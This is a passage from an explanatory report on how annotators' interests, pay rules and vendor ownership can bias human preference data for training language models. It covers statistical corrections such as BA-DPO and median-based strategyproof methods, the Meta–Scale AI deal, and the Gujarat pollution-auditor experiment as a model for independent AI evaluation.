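The method generally needs at least three annotators who have labeled many of the same items, and a bad first guess can lead it to a poor solution. The annotators' labels also fit equally well if the algorithm switches every comment between toxic and harmless and swaps the error rates to match. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, avoid this reversal by assuming that a designated annotator is more likely to flag a true case than a false one, a mild assumption that has to come from outside the data.

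### Errors that come from a common interest

The key assumption is that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, so if one annotator misses a toxic comment, the others are no more likely to miss it than any other toxic comment.

A consistent bias doesn't violate this assumption. An annotator who flags too many comments of every kind has a high rate of false alarms, which the algorithm can account for. The assumption fails when an interest affects only some items, because annotators who share that interest then make mistakes on the same items.

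For example, three annotators who own shares in the same company might compare pairs of answers. In 20% of the pairs, the worse answer comes from their company, and each of them picks it 60% of the time. In the other pairs, each picks the worse answer 10% of the time. Each annotator's overall error rate is therefore 20% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of pairs, but they are all wrong on 4.4%.

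If two disinterested annotators, who also have an error rate of 20%, disagree with all three shareholders on a pair, the algorithm would give the shareholders' choice an 80% chance of being right, even if it used the correct error rates. The true figure is about 46%. In practice the estimate could be further off, because the shareholders agree with each other so often that the algorithm is likely to overestimate their accuracy.

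Ibrahim and colleagues describe a way to correct for annotators whose errors are related. The software groups people whose answers are unusually similar, estimates one collective answer per group, and combines those answers as if each group were a single annotator. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this worked better than ignoring the groups. It would help with the three shareholders, whose votes would count roughly as one.

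If every annotator has the same interest, however, there is only one group, and the algorithm has nothing to compare it with. Hanada and Futami point out that adding examples without adding annotators generally leaves the annotators' bias intact, and that averaging or majority voting doesn't necessarily remove it either.

### A bias term in the training formula

Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) can directly use facts such as which company produced an answer. It adds a bias term to direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way of training a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. All three researchers work on AI at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

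DPO starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed, and the other learns from the comparisons. If the trained copy would write an answer with probability $p$, and the reference model would write it with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, the answer's score is

$$r = \beta \log \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

$\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The experiments use 0.1, so an answer that has become ten times as likely scores 0.23. DPO trains the model to reduce $-\log \sigma(u)$, the same penalty that developers use for reward models, where $u$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.

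Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) changes the penalty for a vote by annotator $i$ to

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + b_i(t_{\text{chosen}} - t_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The terms $t$ and $b_i$ mean the same as in the rating equation, except that a suspect attribute replaces the interest. Training estimates the biases while it adjusts the language model. Arena's style control adds similar terms to a leaderboard, but uses the same coefficients for all voters.

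A vote's effect on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-u - b_i(t_{\text{chosen}} - t_{\text{rejected}}))$, which is large when the model assigned the vote a low probability. The table shows this weight at the start of training, when $u$ is 0, for an annotator whose bias $b_i$ is already known to be 1.5.

| What the annotator chose | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The answer with the attribute over one without it | 0.50 | 0.18 |
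| Either answer, when both or neither have the attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The answer without the attribute over one with it | 0.50 | 0.82 |

This annotator would choose the answer with the attribute 82% of the time even if the two answers were equally good. Her vote for that answer is therefore weak evidence of quality, and the model learns little from it. A vote for the other answer is much stronger evidence because it goes against her bias. Recusal would discard both kinds of vote, whereas this method gives the second kind almost full weight.

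### Planted biases and real ones

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues made a dataset in which they knew the annotators' biases. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from an existing collection and signed most of them with names. Each first name suggested a Black or White woman or man. Some pairs contained the same answer under two different names.

Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair. Their average bias was about 1 toward women's names and about 1 toward Black-coded names, in log-odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry scores. An annotator with a bias of 1 prefers the favored name in 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. The annotators were split into three classes of 20. All three favored women's names, but one leaned slightly against Black-coded names.

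The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average probability that each model signed an answer with a name of the given kind. The BA-DPO column comes from a version that estimates one shared bias per attribute.

| Model and type of name | Before training | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, woman's name | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 89% |
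| Qwen, Black-coded name | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 81% |
| Llama, woman's name | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 95% |
| Llama, Black-coded name | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 93% |

An AI judge scored the corrected models' answers about as highly as those of the DPO models, after the researchers had removed the signatures.

Ordinary DPO amplified the annotators' 73% preference for certain names into near certainty. Fully learning a shared bias of $c$ would multiply the model's odds of using the favored kind of name by $e^{c/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Training stopped long before this point, but a moderate bias that all annotators share can evidently have a very large effect on the model.

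The correction was weaker for Black-coded names, partly because the three classes disagreed. Their average biases were 2.62, 1.11 and −0.34. The mean was 1.13, but the group's combined votes resembled those of people with a bias of only 0.70. The same shrinkage occurs when a jury contains people with opposed biases. In the smaller model, the estimated shared bias was between 0.62 and 0.68, and some of the remaining bias stayed in the language model.

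Another version of the method estimates a bias for each annotator, as a shared average plus an individual deviation. The estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases, but the language model barely changed. The smaller model signed with a woman's name 54.2% of the time instead of 54.9%. The language model isn't told which annotator cast each vote, so only the average bias can affect what it learns. Individual estimates are more useful for checking the annotators, for example to find those who should not rate certain items. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

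They also tried a method designed for disagreement between groups, which gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. It removed only 4–18% of the shift, because reweighting the groups can't do much about a bias they all have.

The simulated annotators voted according to the formula that BA-DPO assumes, so the results show how well the method works when its assumptions are right. The researchers also ran a harder test with real annotators, using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of 227 people. They dropped the ties and used the method to correct for length. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and such answers won 73% of the time.

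DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer on average. BA-DPO removed 45–51% of this increase, depending on the version. For the larger model, DPO added 68 tokens and BA-DPO removed 46–50% of the increase.

BA-DPO removed only half of the extra length, but nobody knows how much of that length was bias, since a longer answer is sometimes better. The researchers therefore checked how well each trained model's scores predicted new votes by the same annotators. After DPO, the smaller model predicted votes 12.6 percentage points more accurately when the answers differed in length than when they didn't, which suggests that it had learned the annotators' preference for longer answers. After BA-DPO, the gap was 1.9 points or less, although the uncertainty was several points in either direction. A method built to discourage length removed 77% of the extra length,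 but it seems to have overcorrected, since its gap was −4 points.

None of these annotators had an obvious stake in length. The experiment shows that the method can reduce a real shared bias, but no one has tested it on annotators with a financial or political interest.

### What the votes leave open

Two annotators, Ines and Paul, compare many pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer has a certain attribute, and the two are otherwise equally good. Ines chooses the answer with the attribute 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5), and Paul chooses it 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). Every row of the table fits these votes perfectly.

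| Quality that the attribute adds | Ines's bias | Paul's bias | Ines's log-odds | Paul's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the attribute is worthless and both of them favor it. In the third, it makes answers better, but Ines overrates it and Paul underrates it. The votes show only that Ines's bias is exactly 1 higher than Paul's.

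Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Take any set of scores and biases that fits the votes as well as possible. Adding a constant $c$ to the score of every answer with the attribute, and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias, leaves the probability of each vote unchanged:

$$(r + c) + (b_i - c) = r + b_i.$$

The votes therefore determine how the annotators' biases differ but not their average bias, and more votes or more annotators wouldn't change that. Comparisons in which both answers have the attribute, or neither does, show how good the answers are in other respects, but not whether the attribute itself makes an answer better.

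Even the differences between annotators' biases can be estimated only if shared comparisons link the annotators. Ines and Paul needn't have judged the same pair, as long as a chain of other annotators connects them. If a developer has one group of doctors rate answers in English and another rate answers in Italian, with no comparisons in common, each group has its own unknown average bias, and the developer can't tell which group is more biased. If an annotator always chooses the answer with the attribute, a larger bias always fits those votes better, so the estimate keeps growing.

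### Choosing an anchor

The votes don't determine one number, so the developer needs an anchor to set it. By default, BA-DPO uses the reference model. Training starts with all scores and biases at zero, and the bias terms change much faster than the language model, so they come to account for most of the annotators' shared preference. As a result, the trained model uses the attribute about as often as it did before training.

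This is convenient, but it depends on how the developer sets up training. If the language model learned faster than the bias terms, more of the preference would end up in the model. The model may also be biased before this training begins. Llama signed with a woman's name 46.5% of the time before training and 49.2% after BA-DPO, because BA-DPO kept it close to its starting point. If an earlier round of training had raised that rate to 80%, staying close to the starting point would have preserved most of the bias.

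A developer can instead choose a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on the smaller DPO model, which used women's names 96% of the time and Black-coded names 99% of the time. Without using annotators, they turned the model's own answers into pairs that differed only in the name, then trained the model on them with a fixed bias term. The theoretically correct setting lowered both rates only to about 75%. After recalibration, the rates averaged 50% for women's names and 47% for Black-coded names.

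Balanced probabilities still didn't produce balanced signatures. In one run, 69% of the names the model wrote were Black women's, because the text generation procedure concentrates on the few most likely names. Anyone who sets a target should therefore check the finished answers as well as the probabilities.

A target also makes sense only if there is a fair value to aim for. An even split between men's and women's names seems reasonable, but there is no fair number of words. Someone has to choose the target, and Ferrara and colleagues write that "which anchor is right is a normative decision". Deciding how many seats each group gets on a jury is similar, since neither choice can be derived from the ratings.

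For factual questions, a developer can measure bias using verified answers, which depend less on anyone's values. A developer who suspects that annotators favor company X could pair X's correct answers to math problems with known solutions against other companies' correct answers to the same problems. If the answers are equally clear on average and the annotators choose X's 73% of the time, their average bias is about 1. With 400 independent votes, the margin of error would be about 0.2. The developer could then fix the average bias at 1 for the rest of the data and use training to estimate only how each annotator differs from that average.

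Verified answers also help Dawid and Skene's method. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a few true labels can make its estimates of annotators' error rates more accurate.

This method is weakest when it applies a bias estimate from checkable questions to questions that can't be checked. Annotators may be more careful when somebody can prove them wrong, so an estimate from math problems could be too low for essays or business advice. An activist's bias in judging political answers might not show up on questions with agreed solutions. A developer should therefore choose checkable questions as similar as possible to the ones that matter. For a question about a tax bill, that might mean checking whether a summary states the rates correctly, even though an answer key can't cover whether its emphasis is fair.

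Ferrara and colleagues suggest another anchor for future work, a small set of votes from annotators known to be unbiased. This would bring back some of the difficulties of recusal, since the developer would have to find such people and judge their neutrality correctly. If the supposedly neutral annotators have a bias of 0.3, the estimates for everyone else will be 0.3 too low. However, a few dozen carefully checked people could anchor the ratings of thousands, which is much cheaper than replacing everyone who has a stake.

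### The attribute has to have a name

The Community Notes algorithm uses the ratings to infer a dimension on which raters disagree. BA-DPO can correct a bias that all annotators share, but the developer has to specify in advance which attribute of an answer the bias concerns and be able to detect that attribute in each answer.

Leaving out one bias can make the method much worse at correcting another. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only the bias toward women's names, the method removed 28% of the shift toward those names, compared with 89% when they also specified the bias toward Black-coded names. The shift toward Black-coded names hardly changed. The model increasingly used the names of Black women, so the unspecified bias brought back much of the shift toward women's names. They ran this check only once, but the effect was large.

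Something similar happened with MultiPref. At its published strength, the method for discouraging length cut the smaller model's answers to an average of 138 tokens, but the share of answers with formatting such as headings and lists rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. The annotators liked both length and formatting, and when the method penalized length, the model relied more on formatting.

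The same could happen when annotators have a stake in what they judge. Suppose a group of them favors company X, whose models tend to be cheerful and to end with a question. If the developer marks which answers came from X, the bias term can capture all of the favoritism. If the developer corrects only for cheerfulness, the model may learn to end with questions instead. Marking the source is therefore better than guessing which features reveal it.

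Modeling content interests requires labels, as recusal does, and labeling mistakes would leave some of the bias in place. Using a long list of suspect attributes instead is risky, because some of them may partly reflect quality. For example, if careful medical answers recommend seeing a doctor more often, treating that recommendation purely as a sign of doctors' self-interest could make the model's advice worse.

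### Annotators who vote to steer the model

The bias term is designed for annotators who lean steadily one way but otherwise vote sincerely. Someone who wants to influence the finished model may do better by reporting a preference they don't hold. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two annotators, which is easier to follow with some invented details.

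Omar cares only about brevity, and Lea cares only about sources. The developer can train the model to write in a mixed style, which scores 0.5 for both brevity and sources, or in a terse style, which scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for sources. The developer estimates from their votes how much each person values each feature, then picks the style with the higher total estimated value to the two of them.

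| | Mixed style | Terse style |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to Omar | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Real value to Lea | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to Omar if he pretends to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Omar pretends and Lea is honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Omar and Lea both vote honestly, the developer chooses the mixed style. If Omar votes as though he disliked sources as much as he likes brevity, the terse style wins, and he gains 0.25 while Lea loses 0.5. A correction for bias toward short answers might miss the problem, because Omar lies only about sources.

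Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad, however many honest annotators there are. The annotator does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

Their alternative estimates from each annotator's votes how much he or she values each feature, then takes the median for each feature separately. If Omar, Lea and a third annotator give sources weights of 0, 1 and 0.4, the mean is 0.47 and the median is 0.4. If Omar instead votes as if his weight were −3, the mean falls to −0.53 and a model trained on it would learn to avoid sources, but the median is still 0.4.

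Real votes give only rough estimates of these weights, so the method calculates a plausible range for each annotator. It then looks for the model that does best under the least favorable medians within those ranges. The researchers call this a pessimistic median.

An annotator can provably gain only a little by misreporting. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, the possible gain is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit also depends on how varied the comparisons are. They have to be informative about every model an annotator might try to produce by lying, not only about the best one.

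The method has a cost in quality too. With $k$ honest annotators, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first part arises because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second part comes from errors in estimating each person's weights, and it grows with the number of people. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to judge 100 times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing. The formula is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller, but it suggests that the method suits a small panel of busy annotators better than a crowd that votes once or twice.

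The proofs also assume that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Omar's example breaks the second assumption, because the developer can't adopt the terse style without giving up sources. Omar has a reason to lie about sources because they compete with something he wants. Real features often compete, for example when a more cautious answer is less direct, and the guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

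Without an assumption of this kind, the price of complete protection is very high. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method never gives any of $k$ annotators a reason to lie, there are situations in which it achieves no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total value. With 100 annotators, that is 1%. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which says that a rule that is immune to strategic voting must either follow one person's wishes or choose between only two options. (Rules that involve chance can mix the two.)

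Following one annotator can sacrifice most of the value available to the group. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine, and all of them value an eleventh style at almost 1. A rule that follows one annotator produces a total value of 1, while the eleventh style would produce nearly 10. Developers are therefore likely to accept a method that leaves annotators a small incentive to lie, such as the median method, in exchange for a much better model.

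The median keeps annotators from gaining by exaggeration, but it doesn't correct sincere bias. An annotator who owns shares in company X and really prefers its answers is voting truthfully by this definition. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the people whose preferences should count, so they have no reason to subtract any bias. If most of the annotators own shares in X, the median will be biased toward X too.

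A developer could combine the two methods by subtracting each annotator's estimated bias before taking the median. But that would give shareholders a new reason to misreport. By voting against X when the outcome matters little to them, they could lower their estimated bias and make their other votes for X count for more. Neither paper's guarantees apply to this combination, so the developer would need to test how much annotators could gain by hiding a bias.

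## Who hires and pays the raters

Developers often buy ratings from vendors, which recruit annotators and manage their work. The vendor has its own interests, and so does the developer, which writes the instructions and fits the statistical model. In June 2025 Meta bought a large share of a vendor that also worked for its rivals, and the rivals' reactions suggest which interests they took seriously.

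### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI supplies developers with data that people have labeled or rated. Meta paid around $15 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in the company, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its previous value. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board.

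Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million there in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. It decided to leave after news of Scale's deal with Meta. Microsoft was also pulling back and xAI was looking to leave, according to the unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

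OpenAI's reasons for leaving Scale are less clear. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that the company confirmed its departure days after the Meta deal. A spokesperson said OpenAI had already been winding down the work because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. But right after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer signaled the company would keep working with Scale. Google had also been looking for other vendors for more than a year, so the deal probably sped up a change that had already begun.

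To reassure its customers, Scale promised in a statement on its website, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. The statement also said that Wang would take no part in daily operations and that directors would recuse themselves to manage conflicts of interest. *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reported that Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta had "no preferential access".

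Several longtime customers, including rivals of Meta, stopped doing business with Scale anyway, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. In late 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that helps large AI companies improve their models. Scale says it is still investing in that work. In July it claimed customer growth in both its data business and its applications business, which builds AI tools for other organizations (Scale AI, 2026). Dina (2026) reports that the applications business is on track to overtake the data business within 18 months, in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*.

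Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (December 2026) lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the US Defense Department and Meta among Scale's customers. Of these, only Meta is a major developer of language models. The article also describes Wang as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. If that is correct, Meta could have more influence over Scale than its lack of voting rights suggests.

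### Leaked secrets and biased ratings

Reuters' sources described a worry about confidentiality. Customers often give Scale proprietary data and unreleased products to work on, and they feared that Meta would learn about their research plans. That would be a good reason to leave even if every rating were honest. None of the reports contains evidence that Scale's annotators favored Meta, or mentions a customer complaining that they did.

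Favoritism would also have had little effect on most training data. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons between answers from the family of models they are training, because other models write differently. If Google buys such comparisons, both answers come from Google, so $t_A$ and $t_B$ are equal in the rating equation and a bias against Google cancels out.

A vendor that wanted to help a rival could still deliver careless work. If one in ten votes were decided by a coin toss, an answer that should win 73% of its comparisons would win 71%, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale would fall from 1 to about 0.89. The customer could discover this by sending some of the same pairs to a second vendor.

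The conflict is more serious when annotators compare Google's answers with Meta's. Most annotators have no reason to care what Meta's shares are worth, so the vendor would have to influence the ratings through its instructions, its choice of annotators or which ratings it accepts. That would be hard to hide from a large workforce. The risk seems real but modest, and Wang's recusal from board decisions would do little to reduce it, since Meta would still own almost half of the company.

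Scale's competitors had a reason to play up the problem. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was now essential, and Handshake's chief executive said demand for its services had tripled overnight. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, said many laboratories wanted to hire their own annotators to keep their data secure. Annotators hired this way work directly for the company whose model they rate.

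### What annotators gain by their answers

Most annotators have a more immediate stake in their own pay than in their vendor's value. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that public reporting on data work describes low pay, insecure contracts and high volumes. Some vendors reportedly charge customers far more than they pay workers. Most of the evidence comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

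The effect of pay on ratings depends on how the pay is calculated. In an invented example, an annotator might judge 10 pairs an hour carefully and match the vendor's reference answer 85% of the time, or judge 30 pairs an hour quickly and match it 65% of the time. At a fixed rate per pair, the annotator would earn three times as much per hour by working quickly, while an hourly wage would pay the same either way.

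| Pay rule | Careful work, per hour | Quick work, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour | $20 | $20 |
| $2 a pair | $20 | $60 |
| $2 a pair, only if the answer matches | $17 | $39 |
| $2 for a match, minus $4 for a mismatch | $11 | −$3 |

Rejecting bad answers isn't enough to make careful work pay, because quick annotators make up for the rejections with volume. Fining annotators for bad answers would be enough, but few people would accept a job in which honest mistakes cost them money. A vendor is more likely to stop offering work to people whose answers often don't match, which has a similar effect on anyone who needs the next project.

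The effect of this rule depends on where the reference answer comes from. If it is another annotator's choice, the rule rewards guessing what others will say. Say an annotator prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 70% of her colleagues to choose the longer one. She can expect to be paid 30% of the time if she votes honestly and 70% of the time if she votes for the longer answer. If everyone has the same expectation and acts on it, the longer answer wins unanimously, even if most of them privately prefer the shorter one. Dawid and Skene's method would rate these annotators as extremely reliable.

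If the reference comes from the customer's guidelines, annotators learn what the customer wants. Lambert describes a typical contract in which ratings arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and customers expect to discard a larger share of the early data. Calibration is a sensible way to clear up misunderstandings, but it also teaches annotators to apply any priority the customer has.

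Vendors want repeat business, and customers hope to see the data improving their model by the fourth or fifth week, so a vendor has a reason to encourage whatever choices raise the model's test scores. Lambert also writes that vendors tend to give priority to customers with large budgets or influential brands, and that some have delivered what they promised only after threats of legal or financial action. A small research group that buys ratings to check a large developer's claims may therefore get slower or poorer service than the developer.

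### Teaching a possible replacement

Vendors increasingly hire people with specialized knowledge. Reuters mentions historians and scientists, and reports that a single annotation could cost as much as $100. Some of them are helping to train models that may later compete with them for work. These raters have the same source interest as the accountant, but their ratings change the model as well as measure it.

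An annotator would rarely gain by deliberately choosing worse answers to protect her profession. If losing her profession would cost her $500,000, and her own votes changed the chance of that by one in a million, sabotage would be worth 50 cents to her. Losing a single $50 task would cost her 100 times as much. The calculation changes if many members of a profession coordinate, and it doesn't apply if resentment affects their judgment without a deliberate choice. The readers who judged Queneau's stories had no income to protect, but the labels still changed their choices.

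Vendors and annotators may also have a stake in the work continuing. Once a model's answers no longer need correction, the developer has less reason to pay for ratings, which gives both some reason to keep finding faults. This hardly matters when annotators only compare two answers, because one of them wins anyway. It matters more when they write criticisms or say whether an answer is good enough to release.

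Lambert treats the influence of annotators' workplaces on preference data as an open question. A developer could again compare working experts with retired ones to measure how a stake in the profession affects ratings.

### A proposal to audit working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work under distressing conditions for a long time may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional support. This preference isn't an interest as defined here, since a distressed annotator gains nothing when the sympathetic answer wins. But its cause is structural and could affect many annotators in the same way.

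The strain might come from earlier work, if people move between labeling violent material and comparing answers for the same vendor. It might also come from the comparisons themselves when the prompts concern suicide or abuse.

Their argument starts with simple arithmetic. Let $p_0$ be the normal chance that annotators choose the more sympathetic answer, $f$ the share of ratings made under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises that chance. The overall chance becomes

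$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If strain affects 20% of the ratings and raises the chance that a rater picks the favored answer by 15 percentage points in those ratings, the overall chance rises by 3 points. A change from 50% to 53% corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. Further training can magnify this difference. In theory, fully optimized training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, which turns an even chance into 77%.

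Hiring more annotators wouldn't remove the 3 points. Shared conditions also make a large workforce's ratings less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and their ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are about as informative as the ratings of 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that all these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured the correlation among such annotators.

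The paper proposes an audit and does not yet report any measured effect. Its most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for unconditional support grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing this would require records that vendors and developers keep private. Stable ratings over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, would weaken the hypothesis.

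Outsiders can examine only the finished models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software would measure features of the answers, including how early they offer sympathy and how often they suggest a practical next step. Strained annotators should have made the model more sympathetic mainly on distressing topics, whereas a company that wanted a friendly model might have made it warmer everywhere.

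The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, using five answers to each prompt at every stage, or 3,000 answers in total. Because GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used to train this model, the pilot can't show how working conditions affect human raters. The paper acknowledges this and presents the pilot as a test of its measurements.

An experiment on annotators would be more informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, subject to ethical review. A gentler version would randomly assign some annotators shorter shifts and more breaks, then have everyone rate the same pairs. A vendor could test pay rules the same way, for example by paying half of its annotators by the hour and half by the pair.

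### Why the usual remedies don't reach the employer

Annotators who fear losing work can recuse themselves, but their replacements have the same employer and need the next project just as much. If the acceptance rule leads everyone to rate warm answers 0.5 points too high, replacing half or even all of the annotators leaves that bias unchanged. Changing vendors helps if the interest belongs to the vendor, as Google evidently hoped when it decided to leave Scale, but not if the interest is built into the instructions, because the customer takes those to the next vendor.

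Blinded annotators still know who pays them and which answers the vendor tends to reject. A developer could also hide its own name, which might discourage annotators from trying to please a famous client. But annotators need the guidelines to do the job, and the guidelines contain the client's priorities.

Aggregating votes doesn't cancel out a bias that comes from the pay rule, because the bias affects every rater and the votes alone can't distinguish it from quality. A second problem is that the developer usually fits the bias model. In BA-DPO, for instance, the developer chooses which attributes to treat as suspect and which anchor to use. A company that earns more from long conversations could correct its data for answer length, announce the correction, and never include flattery among the attributes. The flattery would then remain even though the method worked as intended.

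To expose such a choice, an outsider would need the raw ratings, the guidelines and the rules for accepting work as well as the published method, and would then have to pay for a sample of new ratings under different rules.

### Changing who pays in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment tested a change in who hires and pays pollution auditors. Plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the usual system, the plant chooses the auditor and pays for the report.

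Under the old system's safeguards, audit teams needed certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The trial summary from 3ie, an organization that funds studies of development programs, puts 233 of them in the treatment group. For these plants, the researchers changed four things:

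- They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings had been.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the technical agencies also took readings at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors against independent measurements.

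Under the old system, 29% of the reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were only just below it, which looked less suspicious than a very low reading would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. Under the new one, reported readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which made up 50% to 70% of the shortfall.

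Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under one system with his reports under the other. The same auditors reported more truthfully when someone else paid them and checked their work, which largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest people.

Pollution in the treatment group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants stood to lose the most from an accurate report.

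All four changes came together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the pay for accuracy in the second year helped on its own. They also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake.

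### What AI evaluation could borrow

The closest match in AI is an evaluation that outsiders rely on but the rated company partly funds. Arena, which sells services to companies on its leaderboard, partly fits this description. Training data is different because the developer buys ratings for its own use, and a central fund wouldn't change what kind of model the developer wants.

For a public evaluation, developers could pay into a fund that chooses the vendor at random and pays a flat rate. Random assignment costs little, but it might send an unreleased Google model to a vendor partly owned by Meta, the kind of conflict that drove customers away from Scale. The fund could limit the evaluation to released models, or exclude any vendor in which a rival has a large stake. This form of recusal would be useful as long as enough independent vendors remained.

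The flat rate has to be high enough to pay for careful work. An evaluation with 2,000 comparisons, each rated by three experts at $100 a rating, the top price Reuters mentions, would cost $600,000. Repeating 20% of the ratings at the same price would add $120,000, and running the fund would cost extra. A large developer can afford this, but most academic groups can't, so fees might have to depend on a company's size.

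Spot checks are harder here than in Gujarat because no instrument measures the quality of an answer. Even the experts in GDPval often disagreed with each other, so one disagreement between a rater and a checker is weak evidence of bias. Averages are more useful. If a vendor's raters prefer a certain company's model in 60% of 400 comparisons, and independent checkers prefer it in 50% of another 400 chosen at random, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The checkers need a different employer, and the raters shouldn't know which comparisons the checkers will repeat.

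Paying raters for accuracy is the riskiest part to copy. A bonus for agreeing with the checkers would encourage raters to guess the checkers' tastes, just as a bonus for agreeing with colleagues encourages them to guess their colleagues'. It would be safer to mix in some comparisons whose answers have been verified and base the bonus only on those, although this rewards care on factual questions more than on questions of style or judgment.

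The fund would also need some authority. In Gujarat, a plant that fails to submit an audit can lose its water and electricity, and the plants in the treatment group had to accept the auditor they got. A developer that expects a poor result could decline to join a voluntary fund, unless its customers refused to buy models that hadn't been independently evaluated. And if the developers ran the fund together, they could agree on instructions that suited all of them, for example by choosing tasks on which AI models compare well with human professionals.
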